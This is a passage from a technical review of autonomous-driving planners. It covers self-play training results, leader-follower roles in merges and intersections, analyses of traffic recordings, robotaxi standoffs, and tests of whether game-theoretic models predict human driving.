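The network was trained without any human driving data, yet it beat planners built specially for each of three benchmarks. On nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues traced all 15 to faulty starting positions, sensor noise, other vehicles running red lights or pedestrians walking into the car. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged only five to be both avoidable and the network's fault.

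Wu and colleagues at Applied Intuition built the successor that performs best on these tests. They trained this policy on real road layouts and added scripted road users, including jaywalkers and crashed vehicles.

| Planner | Method | nuPlan (val14) | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameFormer | Imitation with level-k layers | – | 11 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.13 | 42 |
| SPDM, tuned for InterPlan | Hand-written rules | 91.60 | 63.66 |
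| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Self-play | 93.8 | – |
| Wu and colleagues | Self-play with scripted road users | 94.19 | 70.87 |

The nuPlan scores are weak evidence of how well a planner negotiates. The other vehicles follow a formula that keeps a distance from whatever is ahead of them, so they brake for a car but never compete with it for a gap or try to predict what it will do. Replaying the human driver's recorded driving scores only 82.05, partly because the simulated traffic moves differently from the traffic that driver was responding to. InterPlan is more demanding, with overtaking against oncoming traffic and lane changes in dense traffic. On its larger set of 335 scenarios, the policy of Wu and colleagues scored 95.5 for avoiding collisions that were its fault but only 67.1 for progress along the route.

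These policies receive the exact positions of the vehicles around them, which a real car must estimate from its sensors. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a network in self-play on simple rendered images, then adapted its vision to real camera data. The network slightly outscored planners trained on human driving in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator. At least one company, PlusAI, has adopted the approach, which its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a way to train autonomous trucks.

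It is less clear that self-play works because the policy trains against copies of itself. *DriveZero* (2026) trained one version of its policy in self-play and another as a single car among recorded and rule-driven traffic. The self-play version showed no consistent advantage, even though it trained for twice as many updates. The benefit of self-play may come mainly from the enormous amount of practice, at least on benchmarks where the other vehicles don't negotiate.

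### Conventions that people don't share

The merge game has two pure equilibria, and self-play can settle on either. If the network learns that the car on the ramp always goes first, its copies will merge without ever crashing. But a human on the main road who expects to have priority will hold speed and collide with a network-driven car merging from the ramp, a problem that the self-play results would not have revealed.

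Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found something similar. They trained networks on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them, and set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome of only one encounter, so the way the cars decided who went first had almost nothing to do with the law.

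The same network let pedestrians waiting at crosswalks cross in only 39% of cases. It also pulled out to overtake when a car controlled by the benchmark was coming the other way. Both cars braked, and then neither moved to clear the road. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their networks relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less training. The researchers also chose not to penalise crossing a stop line, because most such lines in Tartu only require drivers to yield. Gigaflow may therefore not have the same fault, but the encounters do show that a penalty for collisions isn't enough to teach right of way. Writing a better reward is hard, and Sisask and colleagues couldn't find a general rule for deciding whether a car had yielded.

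The usual remedy is to add a small amount of human driving data. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a second network in self-play, rewarding it only for reaching its goal safely and penalising it more the further its choices departed from the imitator's. In the merge game, a penalty like this could push the network towards the equilibrium that people use, while self-play teaches it to drive well.

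They tested the result by putting the car among replays of recorded human drivers in 10,000 new scenarios. With self-play alone, the car caused a collision in 2.1% of them. Adding the 30 minutes of human data reduced this to 0.7%. With imitation alone, the rate was 12.5% with 30 minutes of data and still 1.6% with 52 days. Adding human data to self-play also made the car take longer to finish a scenario, 64 time steps on average instead of 38, and it kept longer following distances and cut in less. However, it left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%.

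*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a large model of human driving instead of the small imitator, and rewards the car for actions to which that model assigns high probability. On Waymo's measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, the method scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model.

Wu and colleagues use no human driving data. They rely on the scripted vehicles and random differences between the copies to stop the network from depending on conventions that only the copies share. On an earlier version of Waymo's measure, their simulated traffic scored 0.632 and Gigaflow's 0.619, while recorded human driving scored 0.722. Variety may teach a car to cope with drivers who break its conventions, but it doesn't specifically train the car to follow those drivers' conventions.

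Cornelisse and colleagues also tried the 200 hardest interactions they could find, and the rate of collisions the car caused rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Some of these collisions were almost unavoidable because a replayed vehicle cut in abruptly. A replayed driver can't brake for a car that wasn't in the recording, so a car that relies on others to make room scores worse in these tests, even where a real driver would have made room.

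## Who moves first in real encounters

A robot that plans as the leader gets its 3 points in the merge game only if the human is willing to follow. The human also has a view of who leads, and the rules of the game don't ensure that it matches the robot's.

### When both lead or both follow

If the robot and the human both act as leader, the robot merges, the human holds, and they crash, for −20 each. If both act as follower, each waits for the other and both get 0. On a road they would reassess a moment later, but they will keep waiting unless one of them switches roles.

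Being cautious about taking the lead does little to solve this. Suppose each side thinks it leads with probability p, independently of the other. Both lead with probability p². Exactly one leads with probability 2p(1 − p), and the two sides then get 2 points each on average. The expected payoff for each side is

2 × 2p(1 − p) − 20p² = 4p − 24p².

The best value of p is 1/12, which gives each side an expected score of only 1/6 of a point. If both sides could see the same coin toss and used it to decide who leads, each could expect 2 points. Agreeing on who leads therefore matters far more than how boldly either side behaves.

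In other situations the order of play matters less. If the gap is long enough for both cars to go without a crash, each does best by going, whatever the other does, so who decides first doesn't matter. Two people who meet in a corridor have to pick a side, but may be equally happy to pass on the left or right. If so, they don't care who picks first, as long as one does and the other sees it. In the merge game, each player prefers a different equilibrium, so both want to lead.

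Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2023), in *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding*, simulated a car choosing a gap in traffic, where the other vehicles could yield or assert themselves. They found at least one pure Nash equilibrium in every simulation and, when there were several, chose the one with the lowest total cost. This equilibrium always matched the outcome if either the car or the traffic led. The traffic yielded more often when the car led than when the traffic did.

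Zhang and colleagues then compared a car that planned for this equilibrium with one that always assumed it led, in 200 simulated merges at each of two speeds. At about 10 metres per second, the car that always assumed it led collided in 11% of runs and the equilibrium planner in 5%, with almost identical merging times (6.90 and 6.92 seconds). At about 5 metres per second, always assuming it led saved 0.6 seconds but raised the collision rate from 1% to 6%. They had programmed the drivers in the target lane to be selfish, which made them poor followers, so the car that always assumed it led might have done better in more polite traffic. The car that Fisac and colleagues tested also collided in simulation because it overestimated its influence on the human.

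### Right of way

Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, assign the roles using rules that drivers already know. Their model simulates traffic at junctions without lights or signs. According to US figures they cite, about half of the fatal crashes at or related to junctions happen at junctions of this kind. For each pair of vehicles, the first of these rules that gives an answer decides who leads:

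1. If both vehicles are inside the junction, the one nearer to its exit leads.
2. If at most one is inside, the one nearer to its entrance, or already past it, leads.
3. If they come from adjacent roads, the one on the right leads.
4. If one is going straight and the other is turning, the one going straight leads.

A real driver reacts with a delay and doesn't yet know the leader's current action, unlike the follower in an ordinary Stackelberg game. In the model, the follower therefore chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome, and the leader chooses its best response to that action.

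Suppose the human has right of way in the merge game. Waiting has the better worst case for the robot, so it waits. The human expects this and keeps going. The payoffs are the same as in the ordinary game with the human leading, but the human doesn't have to convince the robot of anything first, because both sides know the rule.

When several vehicles interact, each one evaluates an action against every neighbour separately and judges it by the worst result. This takes much less computation than one large game in which all the vehicles choose in sequence. But the pairwise roles may not form a consistent order. If four cars reach a four-way junction at once, each has another car on its right, so each follows one neighbour and leads another, and no car is first. Li and colleagues note that human drivers also find this situation hard, and that it can end in deadlock.

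Near ties are another problem because the second rule gives the lead to the nearer car, however small the difference. Two drivers who each misjudge the other's distance by a metre may both conclude that they lead. The full algorithm allows for imperfect perception, but a real driver may still judge the distances differently.

On an entry ramp, traffic on the main road usually has priority. This rule is clear, but a robot that follows it in dense traffic has to yield to one driver after another until someone makes room. That driver gives up the role of leader that the rule assigned.

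### Estimating who leads

A robot can try to work out who leads and who follows during the encounter instead of relying on a rule. Yueyuan Li and colleagues describe a planner for forced merges that treats each leader-follower relationship as uncertain and estimates it from the vehicles' movements. The reachability method in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* also relies on such an estimate.

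Until a robot edges over, it often cannot tell whether a driver will lead or follow, just as it often cannot tell whether the driver is attentive or distracted. The robot may therefore have to act as leader to find out whether the driver will follow. It can do this safely only if it starts early enough to fall back if the driver does not.

The other side may also be estimating who will go first. Suppose two robots with the same software approach a crossing at the same speed and distance. Each slows to see what the other will do, takes the other's slowing as a sign that the other is yielding, and speeds up. Each then sees the other speeding up, concludes that the other is going first, and brakes. People do something similar when they meet in a doorway, though small differences in timing usually break the cycle. A robot could add such differences deliberately, for instance by waiting a random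 time before trying again.

### Computing the best order for the group

When one organisation controls all the robots, it can tell them what order to move in. In *Who Plays First?*, Hu, Dragotto and colleagues (2024) look for the order that minimises the total cost to everyone. Four vehicles have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320, so checking every one soon takes too long.

For a given order, the vehicles plan one after another. The first takes its best path, the second plans around the first, and so on. Each vehicle plans only once, so the computation for one order grows in proportion to the number of vehicles. Hu and colleagues prove that the result is a local Stackelberg equilibrium if the vehicles affect one another only through the risk of collision, that risk matters equally to both vehicles in each pair, and the followers can stay clear of the leader even if it changes its path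 slightly.

Their search method, branch and play, rules out many orders at once. Suppose trucks A, B and C are approaching a crossing, and the search finds that the order A, B, C has a total cost of 34. It then puts C first and calculates the cost if A and B each avoid C but ignore each other. If this is already 35, the search can rule out both orders that begin with C, because making A and B avoid each other can only add to the cost.

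If A and B wouldn't collide anyway, their order doesn't matter, so the search needs to consider only one of the two orders. This reduced the average computation time by about half. The method is guaranteed to find the best order only if the path planner always finds the best path. Hu and colleagues used a fast planner that finds locally best paths, so the method may miss the best order.

They tested the method on simulated aircraft flying on collision courses, with 100 runs for each number of aircraft. The table gives the average time until the last aircraft arrived.

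| How the aircraft decide who goes first | 4 aircraft | 5 aircraft | 6 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and play | 20.4 s | 20.5 s | 22.2 s |
| First come, first served | 25.8 s | 29.3 s | 31.8 s |
| Random order | 25.0 s | 28.8 s | 33.6 s |
| No order (approximate Nash equilibrium) | 44.5 s | 48.3 s | 50.9 s |

With six aircraft, 96% of the runs without an order exceeded the 55-second limit, compared with 20% for a random order and 2% for branch and play. With four or five aircraft, a random order did about as well as first come, first served, so having an order seems to matter more than having a sensible one. Some of the difference may come from the software, though, because the version without an order (Nash) used a different solver from the other three.

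Hu and colleagues also used branch and play to coordinate six simulated drones that had to form a half circle around a moving leader. The drones needed 67 seconds on average, compared with 89 seconds with a random order. In a demonstration with four miniature trucks at a roundabout, one truck gave way in the computed order to two others that were about to enter. This goes against the usual traffic rules, but otherwise both entering trucks would have had to wait.

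A human driver who knew only the usual rules would not have expected to give way there. The trucks gave way because a central computer ordered them to and each truck received the planned paths of the trucks ahead. Drivers can't transmit a planned path, and a computer can only estimate how much a delay matters to them. The computed order can also change every few seconds, too fast for a person to keep checking. Even a driver who understood the instruction might not want to lose time so that the group as a whole could save some.

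People follow the order in which a traffic light lets them go, but everyone can see the light, it changes slowly, and the law requires them to obey it. A robot that computes the best order for itself and the drivers around it has no comparable way to make them follow it.

### What traffic recordings show

If people's roles were visible in how they drive, a planner could at least choose the most common order for each situation. Yueyuan Li and colleagues looked for such patterns in 11,879 interactions from six datasets covering highways, junctions, roundabouts and city streets. In each interaction, one car was following another, merging in front of or behind it, or crossing its path.

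They first looked for pairs of vehicles that would have needed the same stretch of road at about the same time. They kept a pair only if at least one vehicle's speed changed clearly more than it normally did with no other vehicle in the way. For merging and crossing, both vehicles also had to reach the shared stretch within a second of each other.

The researchers then identified when each driver began to react. They calculated how fast the vehicle would have gone if the driver had responded only to the road, including its bends and stop lines. A reaction began when the actual speed differed from this by more than 0.3 metres per second and stayed that far off for at least 0.4 seconds. An interaction counted as concurrent if the two drivers' reactions began within 0.4 seconds of each other, and as sequential otherwise.

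Depending on the dataset and the type of interaction, 34% to 59% of interactions were concurrent and 34% to 55% were sequential. In most of the rest, only one vehicle changed its speed. The figures for merges alone are:

| Dataset | Concurrent | Sequential | Stable order among sequential merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 59% | 37% | 87% |
| highD | 44% | 48% | 97% |
| inD | 54% | 45% | 81% |
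| rounD | 51% | 45% | 96% |
| Waymo Open Motion | 52% | 41% | 81% |
| nuPlan | 58% | 34% | 92% |

Concurrent merges were more common in every dataset except highD, which had only 63 merges. Both patterns are common enough that a planner needs to account for them.

Across all types of interaction, the order was stable in 80% to 100% of sequential cases. These figures are weaker evidence for lasting leader and follower roles than they seem, because an order that reversed once still counted as stable. Half of the interactions in each dataset lasted no more than about two to three and a half seconds, which left little time for a second reversal.

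The researchers also checked whether a change by one vehicle led to a new change by the other within two seconds. They found a response in about 41% of the pairs they could assess, on average across the datasets, from 27% in Waymo Open Motion to 48% in highD. They conclude that a vehicle that acts first doesn't necessarily get a response.

In the other 59% of assessable pairs, the second vehicle had begun to change its speed before the first one did. The calculation excludes pairs with no response at all, so the result does not show that drivers ignore one another most of the time.

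The definitions also suggest that the calculation counts each pair in both directions. Suppose Ann brakes and Ben brakes a second later. The pair counts once as a response, from Ann to Ben, and once as a case in which Ann had already changed her speed, from Ben to Ann. A perfectly clear action and response would then score 50%, so 41% is not especially low.

About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds of the other vehicle's change. Drivers usually need longer than that to notice another car slowing down and move a foot to the brake. Many of these drivers probably anticipated the change or reacted to the same thing as the other driver, such as a car braking further ahead.

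### Why the first to act may be the follower

In the merge game, a human who leads holds speed, so a recording shows no change in that driver's behavior. A robot that accepts the follower's role slows down, so it appears to act first even though it is following. The same happens when a cautious driver lets a car on the ramp lead by lifting off the accelerator before that car has started to move over.

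Concurrent changes are just as hard to interpret. In game theory, players move simultaneously if each chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they act at different times. Two drivers who brake at the same moment may have used a wave or a turn signal two seconds earlier to settle who would go first. Li and colleagues measured only vehicle movements, and they say the timing of these movements doesn't establish what drivers knew, wanted or planned.

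Their results are still useful for designing a planner. When a car waits for the other driver to act first, both will often start to adjust at once. A planner that assumes fixed turns will handle such moments badly, whatever the drivers were thinking.

### Two robots with the wrong roles

With robots, researchers can set the roles directly and observe the results. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* describes tests with two one-tenth-scale cars whose paths crossed at right angles. Both cars started from rest, and each used its sensors to estimate its position and speed.

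| Roles | Starting distances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One leads, one follows | Equal | The leader goes and the follower waits |
| Both lead | Equal | They collide |
| Both follow | Equal | Both stay stopped |
| No leader (Nash) | Equal | Both stay stopped |
| No leader (Nash) | One car 20 cm further back | One car passes before the other |

Without a leader, the cars came to a standstill even though waiting for each other isn't an equilibrium in the merge game. This probably happened because each car computes a joint plan but carries out only its own part of it. When two joint plans tie, cars with the same software can both choose the one in which the other goes first. A difference of 20 centimetres was enough to break the tie.

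A car that took the lead still gave way when the other car kept coming at a constant speed. But when both cars took the lead, each planned as if the other would respond.

In the simulation of the test with two leaders, one car reportedly yielded. The researchers attribute the real collision to errors in the cars' estimates of position and speed. But they also report that the centres of the simulated cars came within 2.3 centimetres of each other. Cars of that size would have overlapped at that distance, so the simulation seems to have contained the same collision. The longest decision took less than 0.8 of the 10 milliseconds available, so slow computation wasn't the cause either.

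A robot that always follows is safe in these tests, but it may not take a gap that someone leaves for it. In one test, the other car approached quickly and then braked, which left the junction free. The follower and the car using the Nash planner both stayed where they were, and only the leader went.

### Robotaxis that block each other

In October 2026, pedestrians filmed a standoff between three driverless taxis: a Waymo, a Zoox (owned by Amazon) and a Tesla Cybercab (Herger, 2026, *First Robotaxi Triell*). The cars met on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁*). The person who filmed them said the Waymo kept inching forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of its way, but the street was still blocked after several attempts. The companies' cars had no way to communicate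 with one another.

The two cars may have agreed on who should go first, since one inched forward like a leader and the other reversed like a follower. This explanation fits the description at least as well as a role conflict does. Yielding takes a single decision in the merge game, but on a street lined with parked cars, the follower has to find somewhere to go, and a third car may be in the way. The video doesn't show what any of the cars predicted, so settling the question would take the companies' records.

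Alvarez (2026) reports in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that another standoff in Austin began when a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between it and a second Waymo.

Cars from a single company can block each other too. In December 2025, three Waymos stopped on a dead-end street in San Francisco and kept residents from leaving, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). Two of them appeared to have hit each other, so they may have stopped because of the collision rather than to wait for each other. The street stayed blocked until a Waymo employee arrived, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*.

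A company could give its own fleet a shared tie-breaking rule, or have a central computer assign an order as Hu and colleagues do. Cars from different companies would need a common standard. Neither would show a robot which role a human driver intends to take.

### An experiment that could separate the roles

A follower should behave differently if they can't see what the other car is doing, and a leader should behave differently if they know the other car can't respond. An experiment could vary these two conditions separately while people merge in a driving simulator.

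In some merges, an obstacle would hide the other car's first move for an extra half second. In others, participants would know that the other car was following a fixed path. They would need to practice beforehand, with the fixed car giving way exactly as often as the responsive one. Otherwise they might drive differently just because they expected the fixed car to move differently.

| How the person decides | Effect of hiding the other car's move | Effect of knowing it can't respond |
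|---|---|---|
| Follows | Responds later | None |
| Leads | None | Stops trying to influence it |
| Chooses without waiting to see or trying to influence | None | None |
| Responds and influences | Responds later | Stops trying to influence it |

The researchers should record where participants look and when they move their feet, since both can reveal a decision before the car's speed changes. They should also vary who has right of way and how long the gap is, because the same person may well lead in one merge and follow in the next, and people designing a planner need to know why.

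People take more risks in a simulator because a crash doesn't hurt, so a milder version of the experiment on real roads would be a useful check. An operator of self-driving cars could randomly vary when its cars signal before a merge, within a range that is already normal and safe. Other drivers are responding to the signal if they slow down half a second later when it comes half a second later, and to something else if their timing doesn't change.

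## Whether game models predict human driving

If drivers anticipate each other, a model that includes this anticipation should predict their movements better than one that leaves it out. Comparing the two models' predictions is a better test than recording who changes speed first. Such recordings can't show whether drivers anticipate each other, because a driver who acts first doesn't necessarily get a response, as Yueyuan Li and colleagues found.

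Traffic engineers modelled merging as a game long before anyone needed such models for self-driving cars. Kita (1999), in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, pointed out that many earlier studies had considered only how main-road traffic affects the merging car. Drivers on the main road often change lanes to make room, so each side affects the other. Kita modelled this as a game in which each driver forecasts what the other will do, and applied the model to videotaped traffic at an on-ramp. A case study like this can show that a game describes merging, but to test whether drivers anticipate each other, researchers also need to compare the game with a model that leaves anticipation out.

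### Twenty-five models of one intersection

*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) compared 25 models of drivers at a busy intersection in Waterloo, Ontario. A drone filmed 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians there around midday. For every vehicle turning left or right, the researchers set up a new game each second with the vehicles whose paths might cross its own. Each driver picks a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting for oncoming traffic, and a five-second trajectory for carrying it out. The payoff rewards progress, distance from other vehicles and respect for pedestrians' right of way, with weights the researchers set by hand.

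The models belong to three families:

- **Level 0:** drivers pick the manoeuvre with the best possible outcome (optimists) or the least bad worst case (pessimists), without considering what others want.
- **Level 1:** some drivers are level 0 and the rest respond to level-0 drivers.
- **Noisy Nash:** drivers usually pick a manoeuvre that belongs to a pure Nash equilibrium, and the more an error would cost them, the less often they make it.

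Within each family, the models differ in how drivers evaluate trajectories and how many of the other drivers' trajectories they consider. In some models, drivers consider one typical trajectory for each manoeuvre, while in others they also consider either the most extreme possibilities or random variations.

The noisy Nash models generally matched drivers' behaviour most closely, and they also best predicted the quarter of the data that the researchers had held back. The versions that considered extreme trajectories fitted best. But the noisy Nash model that considered only one trajectory per manoeuvre made the worst predictions of all 25 models. Sarkar and Czarnecki therefore advise using a level-0 or level-1 model if a car can't compute more than one trajectory for each manoeuvre. Assuming an equilibrium helped only when the model also considered a realistic range of things that other drivers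 might do.

The driver's situation affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. All the models were much more accurate when the light was red or amber, probably because most drivers then have to wait, which almost any sensible model predicts. Models of optimistic level-0 drivers did best for people in the middle of a right turn and for people driving aggressively, so modelling anticipation didn't always improve predictions.

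The noisy Nash model also has trouble with the merge game. It sets

P(action) ∝ exp(−λ × loss),

where λ plays the same role as β in the noisy-rationality formula, and the loss is what the driver would give up by switching from an equilibrium to this action. If there are several equilibria, the model uses the one that makes the loss smallest. In the merge game, yielding belongs to one pure equilibrium and holding to the other, so both have a loss of zero. The model then predicts a 50% chance of each, whatever the value of λ. It can therefore predict well across a whole intersection without predicting who will take a contested gap.

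### A game without the other driver's reaction

Some models have the form of a game but don't test anticipation. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, predicts when drivers on German highways will cut into a small gap. The models first calculate the probability P that the driver behind the gap will yield. But in the three most accurate models, cutting in has the same value U whether or not that driver yields. The expected value of cutting in is then

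P × U + (1 − P) × U = U,

so the other driver's expected reaction has no effect on the prediction. The learned weights may still describe what makes a gap attractive. The most precise model was right about 51% of the cut-ins it predicted, but it found only 24% of those that happened. Its overall accuracy was 76.4%, slightly below the 78.5% that it would have achieved by never predicting a cut-in.

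Song also tested an older lane-change game whose developers had reported over 91.5% accuracy on their own data. On the German cut-ins, its overall accuracy was 59.8%, and reportedly only 4.4% of the cut-ins it predicted took place. The 4.4% figure is doubtful because it is inconsistent with Song's other figures. According to Song, the model correctly predicted 39% of the cut-ins and correctly classified 74.3% of the cases in which drivers stayed in lane. Cut-ins made up 21.5% of the data, so about 29% of the predicted cut-ins should have been correct. The older model clearly did worse on the new task, but it's hard to say by how much.

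### Changing only what drivers anticipate

*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates anticipation much better. It uses evening rush-hour recordings from four intersections in Washington, D.C., three of them with traffic lights. In its model, each driver wants to keep to a preferred speed, follow the lane and drive smoothly. Drivers incur penalties for following too closely, heading towards a conflict with crossing traffic and touching another vehicle. Ten parameters describe each driver, including how strongly they care about most of these goals and penalties and how late they notice what others do.

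To fit the parameters, the researchers repeatedly chose values, solved the game with an iterative linear-quadratic method, and measured how far the simulated vehicles were from the recorded ones at each moment. The average error across 819 vehicles fell to 1.00 metre. Two versions of the model without the game fitted almost as well, at 1.03 and 1.05 metres, so the result isn't yet evidence of anticipation. With ten adjustable parameters per vehicle, even a wrong model can reproduce a recording of a few seconds.

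The real test was to predict vehicles that the researchers hadn't used for fitting. Each new vehicle received the average parameters of vehicles making the same movement at the same kind of intersection, with or without traffic lights. The models then had to predict its whole path from its starting state, with no later observations. Khakpour and colleagues compared five models:

- **Game:** each driver minimises their own cost, given the others' plans, and the plans form an approximate Nash equilibrium.
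- **Independent:** each driver minimises their own cost against fixed forecasts, in which everyone else heads for their destination and ignores other vehicles.
- **Cooperative:** all the drivers together minimise the sum of their costs.
- **Learned reward:** one reward function, learned from the recordings, applies to every driver, and each driver expects the others to keep a constant velocity.
- **SUMO:** a widely used traffic simulator moves the vehicles by rules for following and giving way.

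The first three versions use the same costs, vehicle motion, solver and starting guess. The researchers also fitted the parameters separately for each version, so the other two weren't limited to values tuned for the game. If the game predicts better than the independent version, it must therefore be because of how it links the drivers' plans. A comparison with SUMO alone couldn't show this, since SUMO also moves its vehicles differently.

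In the independent version of the corridor game, the robot steps aside by 0.5 metres because it expects the person to walk straight on. The person expects the same of the robot and steps aside by 0.33 metres, so they pass 0.83 metres apart. In the Nash equilibrium, they pass 0.6 metres apart because each expects the other to step aside too. The predictions differ even though the robot's and the person's preferences are the same in both versions.

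### How much anticipation adds

The researchers split the data into ten parts and predicted each part with parameters estimated from the other nine (ten-fold cross-validation). The table gives the average position error in metres for models given each vehicle's route but not its final position. An interaction partner is a vehicle within 20 metres that is directly ahead or on a conflicting path.

| Model | All 819 vehicles | 521 with a partner | 298 without a partner |
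|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| Learned reward | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| SUMO | 11.06 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

The game's advantage over the independent version was 0.47 metres for vehicles with a partner (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.65) and 0.07 metres for those without. Modelling anticipation should help mainly when there is another driver to anticipate, so this pattern is good evidence that linking the drivers' plans caused the improvement. For vehicles with a partner, the game also beat the cooperative version by 0.42 metres. Khakpour and colleagues conclude that these drivers anticipated each other while pursuing their own interests, though they don't claim that drivers actually solve games.

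The improvement is real but small, about 6% of the error for vehicles with a partner. An error of more than 7 metres is longer than most cars and could easily hide a mistake about who goes first. Most of the error is in timing rather than path, partly because the recordings don't include when the lights changed. Predictions over shorter periods are much better. On a separate set of 96 vehicles, the average error was 0.91 metres over the first three seconds and 3.02 metres over the first six. A robot that replans several times a second depends mainly on these early predictions.

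On the same 96 vehicles, the game's advantage in predicting positions disappeared when the models also received each vehicle's end location without its arrival time. All five then had average errors between 4.09 and 4.41 metres, with no significant differences. The advantage therefore depends on what other information the models receive. Anticipation may still matter, because the end location can reveal the result of the negotiation. For example, a car that is still short of the junction at the end of the recording probably waited.

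The independent version is also a fairly weak baseline. Its drivers assume that other people ignore everyone else, which makes them level-1 drivers in level-k reasoning. The result suggests that real drivers reason beyond level 1, but not that they reach an equilibrium. In the corridor game, level-2 reasoning gives sidesteps of 0.33 and 0.17 metres, which are closer than the level-1 sidesteps to the equilibrium's 0.4 and 0.2. A level-2 model might have predicted the Washington drivers as well as the equilibrium model did.

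A predict-then-plan robot could also do better than the independent version. Its predictor would learn from recordings that cars slow down behind other cars, and it would update its forecasts as people moved. The car ahead counts as a partner, and the driver following it benefits from a good forecast of what it will do, but the driver in front has little reason to respond to the one behind. Some of the 0.47 metres may therefore come from better forecasts of the car in front rather than from mutual influence. Separate results for following and crossing would help to settle this.

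Removing all the terms for following, conflicts and contact made the model fit its training data significantly worse, but did not make its predictions for the 96 new vehicles significantly worse. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference. It is also possible that reacting to bad forecasts is worse than not reacting at all, in which case comparing the game with the independent version would make the game look better than it is.

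### A weight that the recordings can't reveal

A parameter is identifiable if the data can distinguish its true value from other values. The weight on avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic is not identifiable. Khakpour and colleagues tried nine values of it between 10 and 1,000 for 55 vehicles with a conflict partner, solving the game again for each value. The typical vehicle's error didn't change when the model was given the end point, and changed by 6 centimetres when it wasn't.

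The formula for the penalty explains why. If the model predicts that two vehicles will be d metres apart a moment later, the penalty is proportional to

w × exp(−d² / (2 × 3²)),

where w is the weight. The exponential is 1 when d is zero and 0.61 at 3 metres, but only 0.011 at 9 metres and less than 0.0001 at 13. The typical predicted separation in the recorded crossings was between 9 and 13 metres. The penalty was therefore close to zero for almost any w, so changing w hardly affected the predicted paths.

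Good drivers avoid the situations that would reveal the weight, but a robot merging into a tight gap needs to predict what drivers do in those situations.

Khakpour and colleagues showed how much the weight matters by simulating conflicts tighter than those in the recordings. They made 93 scenarios from 12 recorded pairs of vehicles by shifting one vehicle in each pair so that the two would reach the conflict point within two seconds of each other. The game controlled both vehicles, planning five seconds ahead and replanning every half second.

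| Conflict weight | Contact barrier | Scenarios with a collision | Typical hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 48% | 2.54 m/s² |
| 100 | Standard | 43% | 2.51 m/s² |
| 316 | Standard | 28% | 2.29 m/s² |
| 1,000 | Standard | 12% | 1.86 m/s² |
| 1,000 | Stiffer | 0% | 1.69 m/s² |

A higher weight made the vehicles adjust earlier, so they collided less often and braked more gently. The remaining collisions happened because the standard contact barrier adds only a limited penalty, and near contact that penalty was sometimes smaller than the penalty for braking. The stiffer barrier follows the rectangular outline of the vehicles with a small margin and has a weight a hundred times higher. With it, no scenario ended in a collision, though in the hardest one a vehicle braked at the limit of 6 m/s². The last row also uses a higher steering weight, which made turns gentler but didn't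 reduce collisions when the researchers tested it with the standard barrier.

The higher conflict and steering weights made the model safer and reduced its cross-validation error from 7.45 to 7.29 metres, about half the improvement that the game had over the independent version. However, the researchers chose these weights for safety and comfort because the data couldn't determine them. A model can therefore predict ordinary traffic well and still collide in nearly half of all tight conflicts.

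The collision tests also don't show how safely a robot would drive among people. Both vehicles in each scenario used the same model with the same weights, so each could correctly predict that the other would be equally careful. A real driver might behave as if the weight were 10. Even if the 93 scenarios had been independent, the true collision rate could be as high as about 3% with no collisions observed. The scenarios came from only 12 pairs of vehicles, so the uncertainty is larger than that.

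### From human drivers to visible robots

The Washington model describes people driving among other people, and they may drive differently around a car they recognise as a robot, even if their preferences stay the same. In the merge game, a human does better by holding if the chance that the other car will merge is below 1/8. Suppose a driver thinks a human on the ramp would push in one time in five, but a robot only one time in twenty. The driver should yield to the human and hold against the robot, although the payoffs are the same in both cases. A model that had learned how often people yield to other humans would be wrong about how often they yield to the robot.

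Some evidence suggests that people drive differently when they recognise that a car is automated. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) reviews a field experiment in which people followed an automated car differently only when they could see that it was automated. In another test, with 18 participants, people accepted smaller gaps around automated vehicles than around human-driven ones. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites the argument that people's reactions depend on how much they trust the technology rather than on how the car drives.

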